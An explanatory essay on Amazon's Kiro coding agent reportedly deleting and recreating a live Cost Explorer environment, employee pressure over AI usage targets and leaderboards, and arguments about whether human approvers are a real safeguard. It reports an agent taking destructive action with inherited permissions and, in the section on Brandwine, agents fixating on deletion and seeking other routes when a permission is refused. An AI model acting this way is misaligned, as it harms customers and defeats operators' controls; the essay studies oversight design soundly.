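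His most demanding proposal is for engineers to work out the most consequential changes again by hand, which he admits would take a lot of time. A quicker option is to have the responsible engineer explain, before release, what a change would do in a specific failure. For the payment service, a colleague might ask what happens if the first charge succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. For Kiro's plan in December, asking what customers would see while Kiro rebuilt the environment would have been enough.

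## November 2025 to June 2026: unease among Amazon staff

Some Amazon employees were complaining about the company's push to use AI before Kiro took down Cost Explorer. Many of their accounts concern deadlines and usage targets, which matter to the argument over human review because people who are short of time check less. Nearly all of those quoted are anonymous. Their accounts are evidence of pressure and opinion, but can't establish how often AI-assisted changes fail in production.

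### The open letter

In late November 2025, about three weeks before the outage, an internal advocacy group published an open letter to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and other leaders. *'Warp-Speed AI Approach Will Do Staggering Damage To Jobs & Earth'* (Kanchwala, 2025) reported 1,039 signers on 1 December, including software engineers, product managers and warehouse workers. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) also lists Whole Foods cashiers and IT support technicians, and reports that the signers were unnamed. Amazon had about 1.53 million employees, so roughly seven in every 10,000 had signed. Others may have agreed but been afraid to sign. A senior software engineer quoted in eWeek's *Amazon Workers Warn Rapid AI Push Risks Jobs, Climate, and Democratic Norms* (2025) described a "culture of fear" around discussing AI's drawbacks at work.

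*Let's Bring AI Hype Back Down To Earth*, the letter from Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, is mostly about other issues. The signers wrote that Amazon's emissions had grown by roughly 35 per cent since 2019, and they objected to new data centres in dry regions and to the company's work for the military and deportation agencies. They also accused Amazon of investing in a future where it would be easier to discard them.

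In a few lines about AI in their daily work, the employees complained of "higher expected output and shorter timelines", orders to build AI tools for wasteful purposes, and little investment in their careers. They wanted working groups of non-managers to have a say in whether their part of the company should use AI at all. They did not mention code review or outages, so it would be a stretch to read the letter as a warning of the December outage.

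eWeek, drawing partly on the Guardian, quotes individual engineers who are more specific, though also unnamed. One, with more than two years at Amazon, said managers expected her team "to do twice as much work because of AI tools", and that the tools were "just not making up that gap". A senior engineer had spent weeks cleaning up after a high-ranking colleague tried to use an AI coding tool on a complicated project. A person did catch the bad code in that case, but the engineer thought starting from scratch would have been easier.

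Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser told Paoli that it was "categorically false" to say the company had abandoned its climate commitments. On job cuts, he pointed to a memo by Beth Galetti, the senior vice-president for staff matters, which described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet. Neither reply addressed the deadlines. By June 2026, two of the group's members, Wigand and Schloesser, had spoken publicly under their own names (Fortune, 2026), but mostly about data centres.

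### Which agent to use, and how often

Amazon's leadership was trying to get its engineers to use Kiro. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes an internal memo that made Kiro the recommended tool and said Amazon did not plan to support additional third-party AI development tools. Peter DeSantis, a senior AWS executive, and Dave Treadwell, who later ran the March meeting on the retail outages, signed the memo, and Amazon confirmed it. Amazon reasonably wanted its engineers' feedback to improve Kiro, but because it sells Kiro, it also had a commercial interest in how much they used it.

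The memo was about three weeks old when Kiro took down Cost Explorer. There is no evidence that the engineers chose Kiro because of the memo or to meet a target.

TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that by February 2026 about 1,500 employees had backed a call on an internal forum for Amazon to formally adopt another coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. Teams needed approval to use it for production code. Some engineers found this awkward because, as Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* explains, they were supposed to sell Claude Code to customers through Bedrock, an AWS platform for AI models. TechRepublic doesn't give the name or job of any of the 1,500.

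These employees wanted a better coding agent, not fewer agents or more review, so their dissatisfaction with Kiro can't be counted as opposition to coding agents in general. They outnumbered the open letter's signers at the start of December, although supporting a forum thread takes less courage than signing a protest to the chief executive. The engineers who objected to the restrictions were asking Amazon to loosen rules that partly served to protect its code and customer data.

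In the Financial Times's February article on the outage, an anonymous senior AWS employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable". This would be more convincing if the employee had warned colleagues beforehand, but no such warning is public. Techzine also relays that an unspecified number of unnamed employees doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work because of the risk of errors.

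The same article is the source for Amazon's usage target. According to Techzine's account of it, Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption closely. The Decoder later gave the figure as more than 80 per cent. Both outlets were relaying the Financial Times, so neither independently confirms the target.

A developer can meet a weekly usage target by asking an AI tool one question, so the target gives people no obvious reason to accept what the tool produces. If the target did weaken review at Amazon, it was probably because managers inferred from it what their superiors cared about.

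### The time it takes to check

In March 2026 the Guardian published interviews with more than half a dozen Amazon employees. According to an account of the interviews in People Matters, a human-resources publication, the employees ranged from software engineers to user experience researchers, and managers routinely asked whether AI could do a task even when the task might not suit the tool. One software developer, quoted in Gizmodo's *Amazon Employees Say AI Is Just Increasing Workload*, said that many colleagues didn't feel much faster with AI, but that management's message was that "speed is the number one priority".

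An engineer in the retail division, identified only as Denny, said the pressure to use AI had led to "worse quality code". The March outages were in that division, but a general complaint about quality can't show what caused them.

Another employee estimated that the tools worked properly about one time in three, and said that checking and correcting the output often took longer than doing the task herself. That is plausible even if the tool is fast. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, asking the tool takes 10 minutes, and checking its answer takes another 15. If the answer is wrong two times in three and she then does the task by hand, the average is 65 minutes, five minutes longer than working without the tool. The tool saves time only if it is right more than about 42 per cent of the time. If she skips the check, she finishes in 10 minutes, but about two-thirds of the work she submits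 is wrong.

Her estimate is one person's impression of the tools she had in early 2026, and newer models would probably do better. Engineers would then spend less effort on checking for each success, but they would also be more tempted to skip the check.

Amazon spokesperson Montana MacLachlan told Gizmodo that the Guardian was "drawing broad conclusions from a small number of interviews". MacLachlan said that teams had a say in how and when they used AI, and that employees were spending less time on rote work. The objection to the small number of interviews is fair, because Amazon had about 350,000 corporate employees and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. But MacLachlan gave no figures either, only a general assurance.

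Later that month, an unnamed Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had stopped reviewing code "altogether". The engineer also said that even technically skilled staff were moving into a "review role" while AI did much of the implementation. If both remarks are accurate, some engineers were neglecting what had become the main part of their job. But "altogether" is probably too strong for Amazon as a whole. One engineer sees the work of a few teams at most, and most pull requests at the firm that He and colleagues studied still received some human review. Amazon's reply to Nolan addressed the outages and the March meeting but not the claim that people had stopped reviewing code.

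### When the deadline outruns the tool

The engineer whose team had to do twice as much work was describing a shortage of time, and even a good tool can create one. For example, an engineer might complete ten changes in a 40-hour week, spending three hours writing each one and an hour checking it. With an agent, she might spend only an hour directing the work on each change but an hour and a half checking it, because she didn't write the code and has to work out what it does. Each change would then take two and a half hours instead of four, so she could complete 16 a week, 60 per cent more than before, and check them all properly.

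Her manager has heard that AI doubles output and asks for 20 changes. Directing the agent takes 20 hours, which leaves 20 for checking. That is one hour per change, but she needs an hour and a half, so she must either skip a third of the checking or work ten extra hours. She will probably skip the checking, because everyone notices a missed deadline and an unchecked change usually works.

This is the most convincing explanation in the staff accounts of how pressure could weaken review, and it doesn't assume that anyone is lazy. If it is right, Amazon could address the problem without restricting its agents, by basing deadlines on how long a fully checked change takes. Better AI reviewers could also help if they took over some of the hour and a half.

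Some evidence from outside Amazon fits the idea that new work takes up the time AI saves. ActivTrak, which sells workforce analytics, examined the activity of 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations over three years. According to Gizmodo, it found that AI sped up some tasks, but that people who adopted AI then spent more time on every category of work it measured. Emails rose by 104 per cent and chat messages by 145 per cent. Employees whose workload was already growing may have been quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. ActivTrak also measured activity, which is little evidence of how carefully anyone read code.

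In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30 per cent of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17 per cent of junior developers. Nolan attributes the gap to juniors not yet seeing the faults they let through. If so, the developers who feel they gain most from AI may be those who check its output least, and a manager who sets deadlines by how much time they think they save will set them too short. But senior developers may simply get harder tasks, on which AI makes more mistakes.

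None of this measures failures at Amazon. To test the explanation, the company would have to compare incidents per production change between teams whose deadlines tightened after they adopted AI and teams whose deadlines didn't. The staff who spoke to reporters could not have made that comparison, and Amazon has not published one.

### Tokenmaxxing and Kirorank

In 2026 Amazon employees could also compare their AI use on internal leaderboards, which counted tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The Financial Times reported in May that some staff were running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the rankings, a practice called tokenmaxxing. The Decoder quotes two unnamed employees from that report. One said there was "so much pressure to use these tools", and the other said that managers were looking at the numbers and that tracking usage "creates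 perverse incentives". Amazon said that token counts played no part in performance reviews.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg (2026), in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, that people naturally use a resource more if they believe it will help them succeed. Roytburg connects this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Luria didn't oppose all incentives, because he thought most people would never change how they work without one.

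The leaderboards probably affected human review less than the deadlines did. A pointless task wastes money, but it doesn't put unchecked code into a live system. An engineer could even climb the ranking by having an agent check its own work repeatedly. But the gaming does show how quickly some engineers change their behaviour in response to a number they think a manager might read.

Amazon closed the best-known leaderboard, Kirorank, in May, and gave more than one explanation. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) quotes the internal announcement as saying that the project had made staff aware of what AI could do, as intended. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, citing the Financial Times, Treadwell told employees that inflated usage had cost the company money, and added, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." A spokesperson said Kirorank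 was a test version built by a group of employees and never formally approved by Amazon. These explanations could all be true, but the announcement also mentioned internal badges for AI use, which must have made the scheme look fairly official to participants.

Several employees told 404 Media, a technology news site, that they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Some admitted cheating, including one who did so after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Tech Newsday, apparently describing the same unnamed person, reports that the managers said this in a performance review. Amazon says it does not require teams to use AI tools or track individual usage as a performance metric, and that it monitors tokens to understand costs and efficiency. If the employee's account is right, at least one manager was not following that policy.

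In June, 404 Media's *'Sloppenheimer'* described a Slack channel where Amazon employees shared memes mocking the company's AI coding product and called its output "slop". The memes suggest that the frustration was familiar to colleagues. They are weak evidence about the product's quality, because employees are unlikely to make memes about bugs it fixed correctly.

### What Amazon changed

Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*, citing Business Insider, reports that in May Amazon began allowing staff to use Claude Code, which engineers had asked for, and OpenAI's Codex. Amazon said that teams were still mainly using Kiro and that 83 per cent of its engineers used it, up from the roughly 70 per cent that Slashdot relayed in February. Those figures suggest wide adoption, but some of the May figure may reflect the same gaming that led Amazon to close Kirorank. Neither figure measures how much of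 Kiro's output people kept or how closely they read it.

Amazon also replaced token counts with a measure called "normalised deployments", which heise describes as tracking how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. Engineers would find it harder to inflate this measure with pointless tasks. But if it counts code that reaches production, as its name suggests, engineers who want better scores now have a reason to release AI-assisted changes more often. That incentive could be worse for code review than the one created by token counts.

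In the company's October memo to developers, Terkowitz went further in admitting the problem, conceding that measures such as token use and AI adoption were "deeply flawed" and could do harm if people treated them as targets. Engineers who found that AI didn't help with their work were to document why and tell their manager, since this was "a finding, not a failing". That gives people like those the Guardian interviewed a legitimate way to object, at least in principle.

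However, Amazon kept the measures. Terkowitz wrote that they still correlated well with the results that matter. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Terkowitz encouraged managers to compare the lightest and heaviest AI users on their teams, and that he considered it appropriate for engineers to use such measures, with care, when thinking about their careers. His advice is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement in June that it didn't track usage as a performance metric. An engineer who reads both will probably conclude that usage still counts. No public report says whether the 80 per cent target is still in force.

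Terkowitz also mentioned that Amazon had in some cases measured engineers' work by the number of code changes and reviews. The review count may be the most worrying measure in the memo for anyone relying on human review, because the easiest way to complete more reviews is to spend less time on each.

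## Late March 2026: the Military Times case against the human in the loop

On 26 March, two weeks after Amazon's second correction, Mikey Dickerson argued in Military Times that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". Dickerson was the founding administrator of the US Digital Service and is now a crisis engineer at Layer Aleph. He was writing for defence organisations adopting AI, but if he is right, the peer review Amazon made mandatory after the Kiro outage may not protect it much.

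The op-ed opens with Amazon's retail outages and never mentions Kiro. Dickerson says AI-assisted coding tools "apparently" caused those outages, although Amazon had already said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. The opening example is therefore weak, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it.

### The argument

Dickerson starts from the premise that organisations are putting AI into critical systems faster than they can learn how it fails. When they do consider the risk, they reassure themselves that a person will catch any mistake before it matters.

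He thinks the person will fail at this, first through inattention and later through lack of skill. Nobody can concentrate on a job that is mostly doing nothing. Operators who no longer do the work themselves also gradually forget how to do it, until they can't usefully supervise the machine. The organisation still appears to have someone in charge because a person presses the button.

He expects readers to object that AI is a new kind of technology. He partly agrees, since nobody has used such unpredictable software in high-stakes settings before. But he replies that AI can act only through a larger system of people, processes and machines, and that engineers have spent decades studying how those systems fail. He concludes that, in war, the illusion of human oversight is worse than no oversight, because it "creates confidence without control".

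The op-ed proposes no replacement for the approver. It also allows for people who do more than approve. This matters for Amazon because the colleague who reviews a production change there normally has their own engineering work.

### What happened with the Therac-25

Dickerson's main evidence is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling in late 1982. It treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times greater, and a turntable had to move the right equipment into the beam's path to make it safe for the patient. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what went wrong from lawsuits and regulators' files.

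Manufacturers had traditionally fitted such machines with interlocks, physical devices that keep the beam off unless everything is in position. AECL replaced many of them with software checks. The operator positioned the patient, left the shielded room and typed the prescription at a terminal. If the software detected a fault classed as minor, it paused the treatment, and the operator could resume by pressing "P" for proceed. After five pauses, the machine required a full reset.

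The pauses came often and with little explanation. Some messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to them because most had nothing to do with patient safety.

In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P to resume, got the same result, and kept pressing it until the machine shut the treatment down after the fifth pause. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. A typical single treatment is about 200. This fits Dickerson's description of an operator who restarted the machine several times and unknowingly delivered repeated overdoses.

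Most of his figures are accurate. There were six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of the patients died from the overdose or its complications, though one of the three already had terminal cancer. The Hamilton patient also died, but of her original cancer. His claim that operators restarted the machine "dozens or hundreds of times a day" is only partly supported. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, but the investigation found nothing close to hundreds.

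A more serious problem is his claim that the operator's confirmation was supposed to guarantee safety, when according to Leveson and Turner, AECL relied on the software for that. The operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had little reason to think of herself as a safeguard, since by her account her instructors had told her there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

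Her two accidents, in March and April 1986, don't fit the op-ed well. Both times she typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, quickly changed it to "e" for electron, and started the beam when the screen showed it was ready. The software could move on before it had fully acted on a correction made that quickly. In March the machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and showed the patient had received far too little radiation, so she pressed P. He was getting up from the table to find help when the second dose hit him. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

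In April the intercom worked, and the operator heard a loud noise and her patient moaning. She ran into the room, but he died three weeks later from an overdose. A more attentive operator could not have saved him, because the last screen she had to approve looked correct and the machine delivered the overdose before it displayed any error.

Her skills had not faded either. The fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, and she was quick because she was experienced. The hospital's physicist had to practise before he could edit fast enough to reproduce it.

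A different fault probably caused the last accident, at Yakima, Washington. The software used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position, and on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to give a command at that moment. He could not have known this beforehand, however hard he concentrated, although a clearer error message might have stopped him from pressing P for a second dose.

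Leveson and Turner criticised the cryptic messages but concluded that the user interface was "really a side issue in the accidents". They put more weight on the missing hardware protection. The older Therac-20 contained the same software error that caused the Tyler deaths but had kept its independent protective circuits. At the University of Chicago, students with unusual ways of editing the settings blew the machine's fuses, and nobody was hurt.

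In November 1985, before the Tyler deaths, Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL to make the machine end a treatment after a dose-rate fault, which would have stopped operators from pressing P to continue. AECL only reduced the number of retries from five to three. It eventually agreed to make the machine suspend treatment after dose faults. It also agreed to add a circuit, the nearest equivalent to a narrow cloud role, that would cut the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software did.

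### Too little to do, or too many prompts

The claim that supervisors lose attention and skill is much older than AI coding agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about people who run industrial plants. She pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people lose physical skills they don't use and are slower to recall knowledge they rarely need. An operator who used to run the plant well may therefore be out of practice when it breaks down and needs unusually skilled handling.

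She cited laboratory studies from around 1950 which found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also argued that even a supervisor who never got bored could face "an impossible task". If a company uses a computer because it can weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can, the supervisor can't check each decision as it happens, only whether the result seems acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, it's unclear why it should trust that judgement to catch the computer's mistakes.

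This argument applies only partly to Kiro. A colleague doesn't need to write commands as fast as an agent to see that deleting a live billing service is a bad idea. The argument applies better when the agent proposes something subtle, such as a long sequence of network changes, and the reviewer can only judge whether it looks reasonable.

Dickerson's attention argument and his Therac-25 example are about different problems. Bainbridge's plant operator loses attention because there is too little to respond to. The Therac-25 operators responded to so many prompts that they learned it was nearly always right to press P to proceed. Prompts can remedy the first problem, and Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for rare events, but too many meaningless prompts cause the second. A company that treats them as one problem could easily make one worse while fixing the other.

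Automation complacency is psychologists' term for the loss of attention that comes from relying on a machine. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they described as the first empirical evidence that it affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, at a high or low level, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

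After about 20 minutes, the participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing what it had missed. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied.

That last result fits poorly with the op-ed, which singles out the person whose sole function is to approve, because people in the experiments became complacent when they were busy with something else. It suggests that giving an approver other work, which would help preserve their skills, could also make them somewhat less attentive. An Amazon engineer who reviews a colleague's request between their own tasks is in roughly the same position as the participants, except that the request arrives as a message, whereas the participants had to notice the failures unprompted. The experiments don't refute Dickerson, because half an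 hour in a laboratory is very different from months in a dull job.

The benefit of varying reliability also suggests that planted faults could keep approvers alert as well as test them. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, arguing that operators would stop trusting it. But slightly less trust might help a reviewer of production changes, provided the planted requests could never run.

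### Whether the argument fits December

Dickerson argues that human approvers become bored or complacent. On the public evidence, that doesn't explain the outage, because Kiro's changes in December reportedly needed no second approver. The argument would come closer to explaining it if the engineer had approved a prompt from Kiro out of habit, but whether that happened remains unknown.

His argument bears much more directly on what Amazon did next. Mandatory peer review creates an approver, and whether that person works more like a safeguard or like the P key depends on details that Amazon has not published. The most important is probably how many requests each reviewer gets. (Amazon's own security leadership would criticise repeated approvals in June.)

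Suppose a reviewer receives 20 requests a day, or 5,000 in a working year of 250 days, and five of those 5,000 would cause an outage. Only one request in a thousand is dangerous, so she can go for months without seeing a reason to refuse one. Now suppose all five are among the 50 requests a year that would delete or replace something live, and the company sends her only those. She gets about one a week, and one in ten is dangerous, so she has far more reason to look for mistakes.

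The second arrangement works only if software can reliably pick out those 50, because no person would review a dangerous request that it missed. Picking them out should be fairly easy when the command contains the word "delete". It is harder when CloudFormation replaces a resource in response to a request for a small change, or when the company's records mislabel a live account as a test account.

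### Is a bad approver worse than none?

Dickerson's claim that illusory oversight is worse than none can be right only if the approver's presence makes other people less careful. Otherwise, an approver who catches even one mistake in 20 seems better than nothing.

If an unsupervised agent would cause ten outages a year, adding a reviewer who catches 5 per cent of dangerous changes would reduce that to 9.5, provided nobody else changes their behaviour. But if engineers check less because they know someone else will look, or managers give the agent riskier work, the number of dangerous changes will rise. An increase of just over 5 per cent would cancel out the benefit. If the reviewer caught half of the dangerous changes, their number would have to double for the benefit to disappear. His claim is quite plausible for a reviewer who approves almost everything, and much less so for a mediocre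 one who sometimes pays attention. I know of no measurement that would settle it for Amazon.

The Therac-25 record does contain a good example of false confidence causing harm. After the Hamilton accident, AECL modified the machines and told hospitals that the changes had made them at least 100,000 times safer. A few months later, a patient at Yakima developed striped burns on her hip. The staff considered many explanations and even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that, because of the company's claim, they had not believed an overdose was possible. The hospital kept using the machine, and a year later the machine gave another patient a massive overdose.

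However, the hospital had relied on a technical fix, not a human approver. If Amazon's explanation of the December outage is correct, the engineers there also relied on a technical safeguard, a permission limit that wasn't in place. Dickerson's warning about confidence without control applies at least as well to the technical safeguards recommended as alternatives to human approval. A company needs to test its permission roles and interlocks as well as its reviewers.

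A nominal approver can also do harm after an accident by giving the organisation somebody to blame. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) calls this a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish. DiNapoli gives the example of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew's complacency and overconfidence, but federal investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. An approver at Amazon could similarly have to answer for a role that somebody else wrote and a plan that Kiro produced. Amazon's description of the December outage as "user error" gives engineers some reason to worry about that.

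### The case for approval that means something

DiNapoli agrees with much of Dickerson's criticism. He wants the US Defense Department to stop using the phrase "human in the loop", partly because it sets no minimum for what the human must do. The phrase covers even a person who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on, or one who isn't paying attention.

But he proposes a standard of meaningful human control rather than concluding that human control is an illusion. A person generally meets this standard if they can "understand and shape" what a system does. He compares several earlier definitions. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an advocacy group, asked for an operator who knows the situation, is mentally engaged in the decision, has time to deliberate, and can quickly call off the attack. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, stressed informed decisions,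 trained operators and tested weapons.

An approver who met those conditions would be very different from the Therac-25 operators, who had an unexplained number and a false dose reading. At Amazon, meeting the conditions would require a specific request and a reviewer who can refuse it without having to justify the delay to an impatient manager.

DiNapoli rejects the requirement that a person must always be able to intervene, because many countries already use defensive weapons that don't meet it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, lists several American systems, including the Navy's Phalanx and the Army's Patriot, that can choose and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. The military reason for dropping the human veto is weak in Amazon's case, because an incoming rocket leaves little time for review, while a plan to rebuild a billing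 dashboard can usually wait ten minutes.

ARI favours certifying such weapons before the government awards a contract, so that the armed forces and Congress know where a system is likely to fail. People would then judge the system earlier, when they have time to examine evidence. A company could similarly test an agent on faults in a copy of a live service, then decide which repairs it may carry out alone.

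Others in defence policy had already made Dickerson's central point. Four months earlier, Kahn (2025) wrote in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the phrase "human in the loop" creates "a false sense of security". She also gives an example of human involvement making things worse. The Navy tells F/A-18 fighter pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilots still have to monitor the launch closely.

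Unlike Dickerson, Kahn thinks organisations can do a good deal about over-reliance. She thinks armed forces are unusually well placed to manage it because they can train their operators rigorously and test systems before using them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compared how the Army runs its Patriot missile defences with how the Navy runs its Aegis system. CSET, the research centre that published it, concludes in a summary that organisations can use the same technology differently depending on their training, doctrine and certification, and that efforts to reduce over-reliance can succeed, though mishaps remain possible. The comparison counts against the idea that an approver's attention must fade whatever the organisation does, although it covers only two services and is not an experiment.

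None of these writers has an easy solution to the loss of skill. Reviewers who see fewer requests get less practice at judging them, which adds to the loss of understanding that Ginac describes. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were safe partly because former manual operators were watching them, and that later generations would lack those skills. Most engineers who now review Kiro's work presumably learned to write software without it.

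Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. For an AWS team, that might mean handling some routine repairs without an agent, which would lose some of the time Kiro saves. She expected some managers to find the idea laughable, and said those managers must pay for simulator practice instead.

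## June 2026: Amazon's security leadership questions repeated human approval

Four months after Amazon announced mandatory peer review for production access, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued that people are poor at approving things repeatedly. In a 20 June interview with The Register, relayed by the technology site The Next Web, he said that someone who keeps approving or rejecting an agent's actions will do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". This is his judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the older laboratory research on automation complacency.

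His claim that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard" is milder than the headlines about it. The Next Web and Hembree's *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (2026) both presented him as declaring the whole approach a failure. The Next Web added that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree, and CXM's *Big Tech is Increasingly Moving Beyond 'Human in the Loop'* (2026) described a consensus among the four companies.

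The companies in that consensus agree only loosely. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud was talking about defence against cyberattacks, where waiting for a person helps the attacker. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was arguing for AI systems that learn from a company's workflows. IBM's position is closest to Brandwine's, because it wants people to be accountable at every stage of AI development and warns that a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

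### How a skipped check becomes normal

Brandwine bases his argument on normalization of deviance, the process in which skipped precautions become routine because nothing bad follows at first. He gave a talk on it in 2017 at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference. His example is an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day. After weeks of false alarms her discipline slips, and eventually she misses a real emergency. He stresses that this happens even when someone's life is at stake.

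Skipping a check usually looks like a good decision. Suppose one agent request in a thousand is dangerous, and a reviewer starts approving requests without reading them. She has about a 90 per cent chance of approving the next hundred without causing any harm. If that happens, she will have a hundred apparent reasons to think reading them was a waste of time, and a new colleague who sits beside her will learn to do the job the same way.

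Automation complacency is a decline in one person's attention, whereas a team can normalize a shortcut even when everyone is attentive. Brandwine's concept therefore fits the December outage better than his remark about tired approvers does. There was reportedly no second approver, because the engineers were exempt from the usual rule. An exemption that had caused no trouble could easily have come to seem safe, though this is only a guess.

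Brandwine's critics could also use the emergency room comparison to defend human review. If most alarms are false, a hospital can fix the alarms and keep the nurse, and a company could likewise cut unnecessary approval requests and keep the human reviewer.

### An agent fixed on deletion

Brandwine also described a problem he calls "goal-seeking behavior", in which an agent becomes fixated on one destructive way of doing a task, even though no attacker has tampered with its instructions. For example, an engineer asks an agent to upgrade a database, and the agent becomes fixated on deleting and recreating it.

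This closely resembles what Kiro reportedly did in December, when it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Neither The Next Web nor CXM reports that Brandwine was describing Kiro, and he may have had other cases in mind. Still, his example makes it harder for Amazon to argue that AI's involvement in the outage was a coincidence. If agents are prone to this mistake, an engineer who gives one a repair job takes a risk that an ordinary script doesn't pose in the same form.

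According to Brandwine, telling the agent that it lacks permission doesn't solve the problem, because the agent looks for another way to reach the same goal. That complicates the case for a narrow role. In the earlier invented example of the slow cost dashboard, the engineer's role allowed updates but not deletion. If AWS refused the agent's delete command, the agent could submit an update that renames the dashboard's database instead. CloudFormation carries out some renames by creating a new database and deleting the old one, and companies often let it do this under a separate role with wider permissions. The update would then delete the database even though the agent lacks permission to delete it.

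Brandwine said it helps to tell the agent why it can't do something. Amazon's engineers explain that the action would affect production, and include "don't cause a production impact" in the prompt. He said this had produced "dramatically better results".

A prompt is still a suggestion in Cornwall's sense, and AWS warns customers against relying on one. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, AWS's summary of its 2026 advice to the US standards agency NIST, describes language models as "probabilistic reasoning engines, not security enforcement mechanisms". It calls for fixed controls outside the agent that the agent cannot bypass. The two pieces of advice are compatible, since a good explanation can make an agent attempt harmful actions less often and a fixed control can stop the attempts that remain.

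The explanation also works only if the agent correctly identifies what would affect production. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on AWS research into what the researchers call the intent-execution gap. Agents that reason for a long time without checking the real environment make assumptions about it that become less accurate as they continue, and then issue commands based on those assumptions. An agent that mistakes the live service for a test copy could delete it while following the instruction "don't cause a production impact". Nobody outside Amazon knows whether Kiro identified the Cost Explorer environment as live.

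### Amazon's alternative, applied to December

Brandwine calls Amazon's alternative "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the person who deployed it remains responsible for what it does. Amazon then limits the agent with fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions, and a narrower policy generated for each task. He accepts that none of this is foolproof. AWS has published detailed guidance on building similar controls, so we can work out what each control would have done in December.

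Kiro inherited the engineer's permissions, according to Financial Times sources cited by The Decoder. Giving an agent its own identity avoids this problem. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* now lists reusing a person's credentials or role as a mistake to avoid. If Kiro had used its own role, it would not have received the engineer's surplus permissions, though someone could separately have made Kiro's role too broad.

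Brandwine said that all agents at Amazon have independent identities, so the logs record "this agent did this on behalf of Eric" rather than "Eric did this". That seems to conflict with the account of the December outage. Amazon may have changed its practice since then, although it did not list this among its new safeguards. Alternatively, Kiro may already have had its own name in the logs while acting with the engineer's permissions. AWS warns that people often confuse separate identities with separate permissions, and only separate permissions would have protected Cost Explorer.

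Under Amazon's rule, the engineer who deployed Kiro would have been accountable for the December outage. Brandwine told The Register that if his agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, "that's still my responsibility". Amazon intends the rule to make people think about how they deploy agents without making them afraid to use them. It might have prompted the engineer to check the role first, but it could not have stopped the command, and it barely addresses the responsibility of whoever wrote the role. Amazon had already called the outage "user error", so it's not obvious that a formal rule would have changed much.

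A fixed ban looks much stronger. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends organisation-wide policies against actions that are never appropriate, whatever an individual role allows. A ban on deleting live environments would have stopped Kiro even with the engineer's overly broad role. But a ban that applied only to agents would have required Kiro to have a separate identity, because with the engineer's credentials it would have looked like the engineer. The CloudFormation example has the same weakness, since CloudFormation carries out the final deletion under its own role.

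Deleting a live environment is also sometimes appropriate, such as when a company retires an old service, so Amazon would need exceptions. A person would presumably have to approve them.

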